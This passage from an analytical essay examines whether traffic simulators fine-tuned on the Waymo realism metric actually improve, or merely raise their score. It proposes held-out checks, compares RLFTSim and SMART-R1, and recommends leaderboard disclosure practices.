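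The most convenient held-out measure scores the road users that the RMM ignores. A scene can contain 128 road users, but according to *RLFTSim* the RMM covers only the recording car and up to eight others. Using it as the reward therefore does little directly to improve how the rest are simulated. When *Beyond Simulation* (2025) also scored every road user whose behaviour affects the recording car, some scenes that had looked good turned out to be poorly simulated.

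| Check | Evidence for a real gain | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Road users outside the score | They collide less too | Only the scored ones improve |
| Crash severity | Serious crashes become rarer | Only light scrapes disappear |
| minADE | The best rollout stays close to the recording | It drifts away as the RMM rises |
| Equal training without the RMM | It achieves much less | It achieves about the same |
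| Scenes with the largest gains | Cars yield and avoid crashes | Cars copy labelling errors |
| Human viewers | They prefer the new traffic | They have no preference or prefer the old |
| Planner ranking | It moves closer to real results | It stays the same or gets worse |

An average gain of 0.004 hides much larger gains and losses in individual scenes. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.026 across scenes, which is plausible given *RLFTSim*'s paired test, about 56% of scenes improve and 44% get worse. The developer should look at the scenes with the largest gains and losses and at a random sample, with a list of known labelling errors at hand. If two cars' boxes overlap in the recording and the new simulator has learned to make those cars collide, it may be copying a labelling error.

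By the same figures, viewers who always agreed with the RMM would prefer the new version in 56% of randomly chosen scenes, and a human test would need about 530 comparisons to detect that reliably. If they agreed with the RMM only 70% of the time, the share would drop to about 52% and the test would need about 3,300 comparisons. A more efficient test would use scenes in which the two simulators behave very differently, chosen without regard to which one scored higher.

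The two papers that trained on the RMM reported some of these checks.

| Check | *RLFTSim* | Pei and colleagues (SMART-R1) |
|---|---|---|
| Private test scenes | Yes | Yes |
| minADE | Slightly worse | Worse after the RMM stage, better than CAT-K on the test set |
| Held-out measure at each checkpoint | No, only the RMM and its parts | minADE after each stage |
| Training without the RMM | CAT-K on the same reference model | A second round of CAT-K, on about 880 scenes |
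| Examples | Failures that training fixed | Mainly two contrasting rollouts of one junction |
| Road users outside the score, or crash severity | No | No |
| Human viewers | No | No |
| Planner ranking | No | No |

The most informative entry in *RLFTSim* is the supervised baseline, CAT-K, which achieved about five sixths of the gain without training on the RMM. The comparison is based on passes over the training scenes, not computing time, which differs because MLOO needs four rollouts of every scene. More time probably wouldn't have helped CAT-K, though, because its score was already falling after half a pass.

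At their best checkpoints on the validation sample, MLOO scores 0.0008 higher than CAT-K, a good supervised method. MLOO does better on the features that describe how road users interact, which add 0.0019 to its lead, but worse on the movement and map-based features, which subtract 0.0003 and 0.0008. Compared with the reference model, the reward improved all three groups. On the test set, where the CAT-K entry may come from a different copy of the model, MLOO still does better on interaction and no longer does worse on the map-based features.

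A simulator with RLFTSim's results has improved its score and probably reduced collisions among the scored road users. Imitation could have produced most of the score gain, so that part is not a reason to train on the RMM. It remains unproven that the traffic is more realistic overall or better for testing cars. The developer could reasonably use the new simulator while checking the unscored road users and crash severity, which would only require analyzing existing rollouts. If those checks went badly, CAT-K would be the safer choice.

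The planner test might be inconclusive even if someone ran it. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, gains of 0.06 and 0.11 on an older version of the RMM produced no clear change in the ranking of 64 planners. Detecting the effect of a 0.004 gain would probably require many more planners, or planners chosen because their differences depend on how other drivers respond.

### What a leaderboard should ask

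Leaderboard organizers should ask entrants whether they used the leaderboard's metric, or a close relative, for training, choosing a checkpoint or selecting outputs. Any Inception-based score should count as a close relative of FID. A ban on such entries would be hard to enforce and would exclude methods that may work well. A label beside the score is enough to warn readers that the score is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that never trained on the metric.

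Entrants who trained on the metric should also submit their reference model and a supervised version given the same computing time, so that readers can see how much training on the metric contributed. The organisers should score all versions on the same cases, publish the standard error of the paired difference, and ask for results from several training runs. In the 2025 traffic ranking listed by Pei and colleagues, the top two entries differ by only 0.0006, and retraining the same simulator might change its score by more than that.

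The organisers are best placed to calculate held-out measures. Waymo already receives 32 complete rollouts of every test scene, so it could measure crash severity and the behaviour of unscored road users without asking entrants for more data. Cornelisse suggests testing how drivers coordinate, for example when they yield and how large a gap in traffic they accept. If the organisers announced all these measures in advance, entrants would soon train on them too. The organisers could therefore keep a few secret until the deadline, publish the code and results afterwards, and use different ones the following year.

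A planner test would require entrants to submit a simulator that the organisers can run. The rollouts they upload now are finished recordings, and the cars in them can't respond to a new planner. Submitting and running simulators is a lot of work, so it makes sense to ask this only of the few highest-ranked entries.
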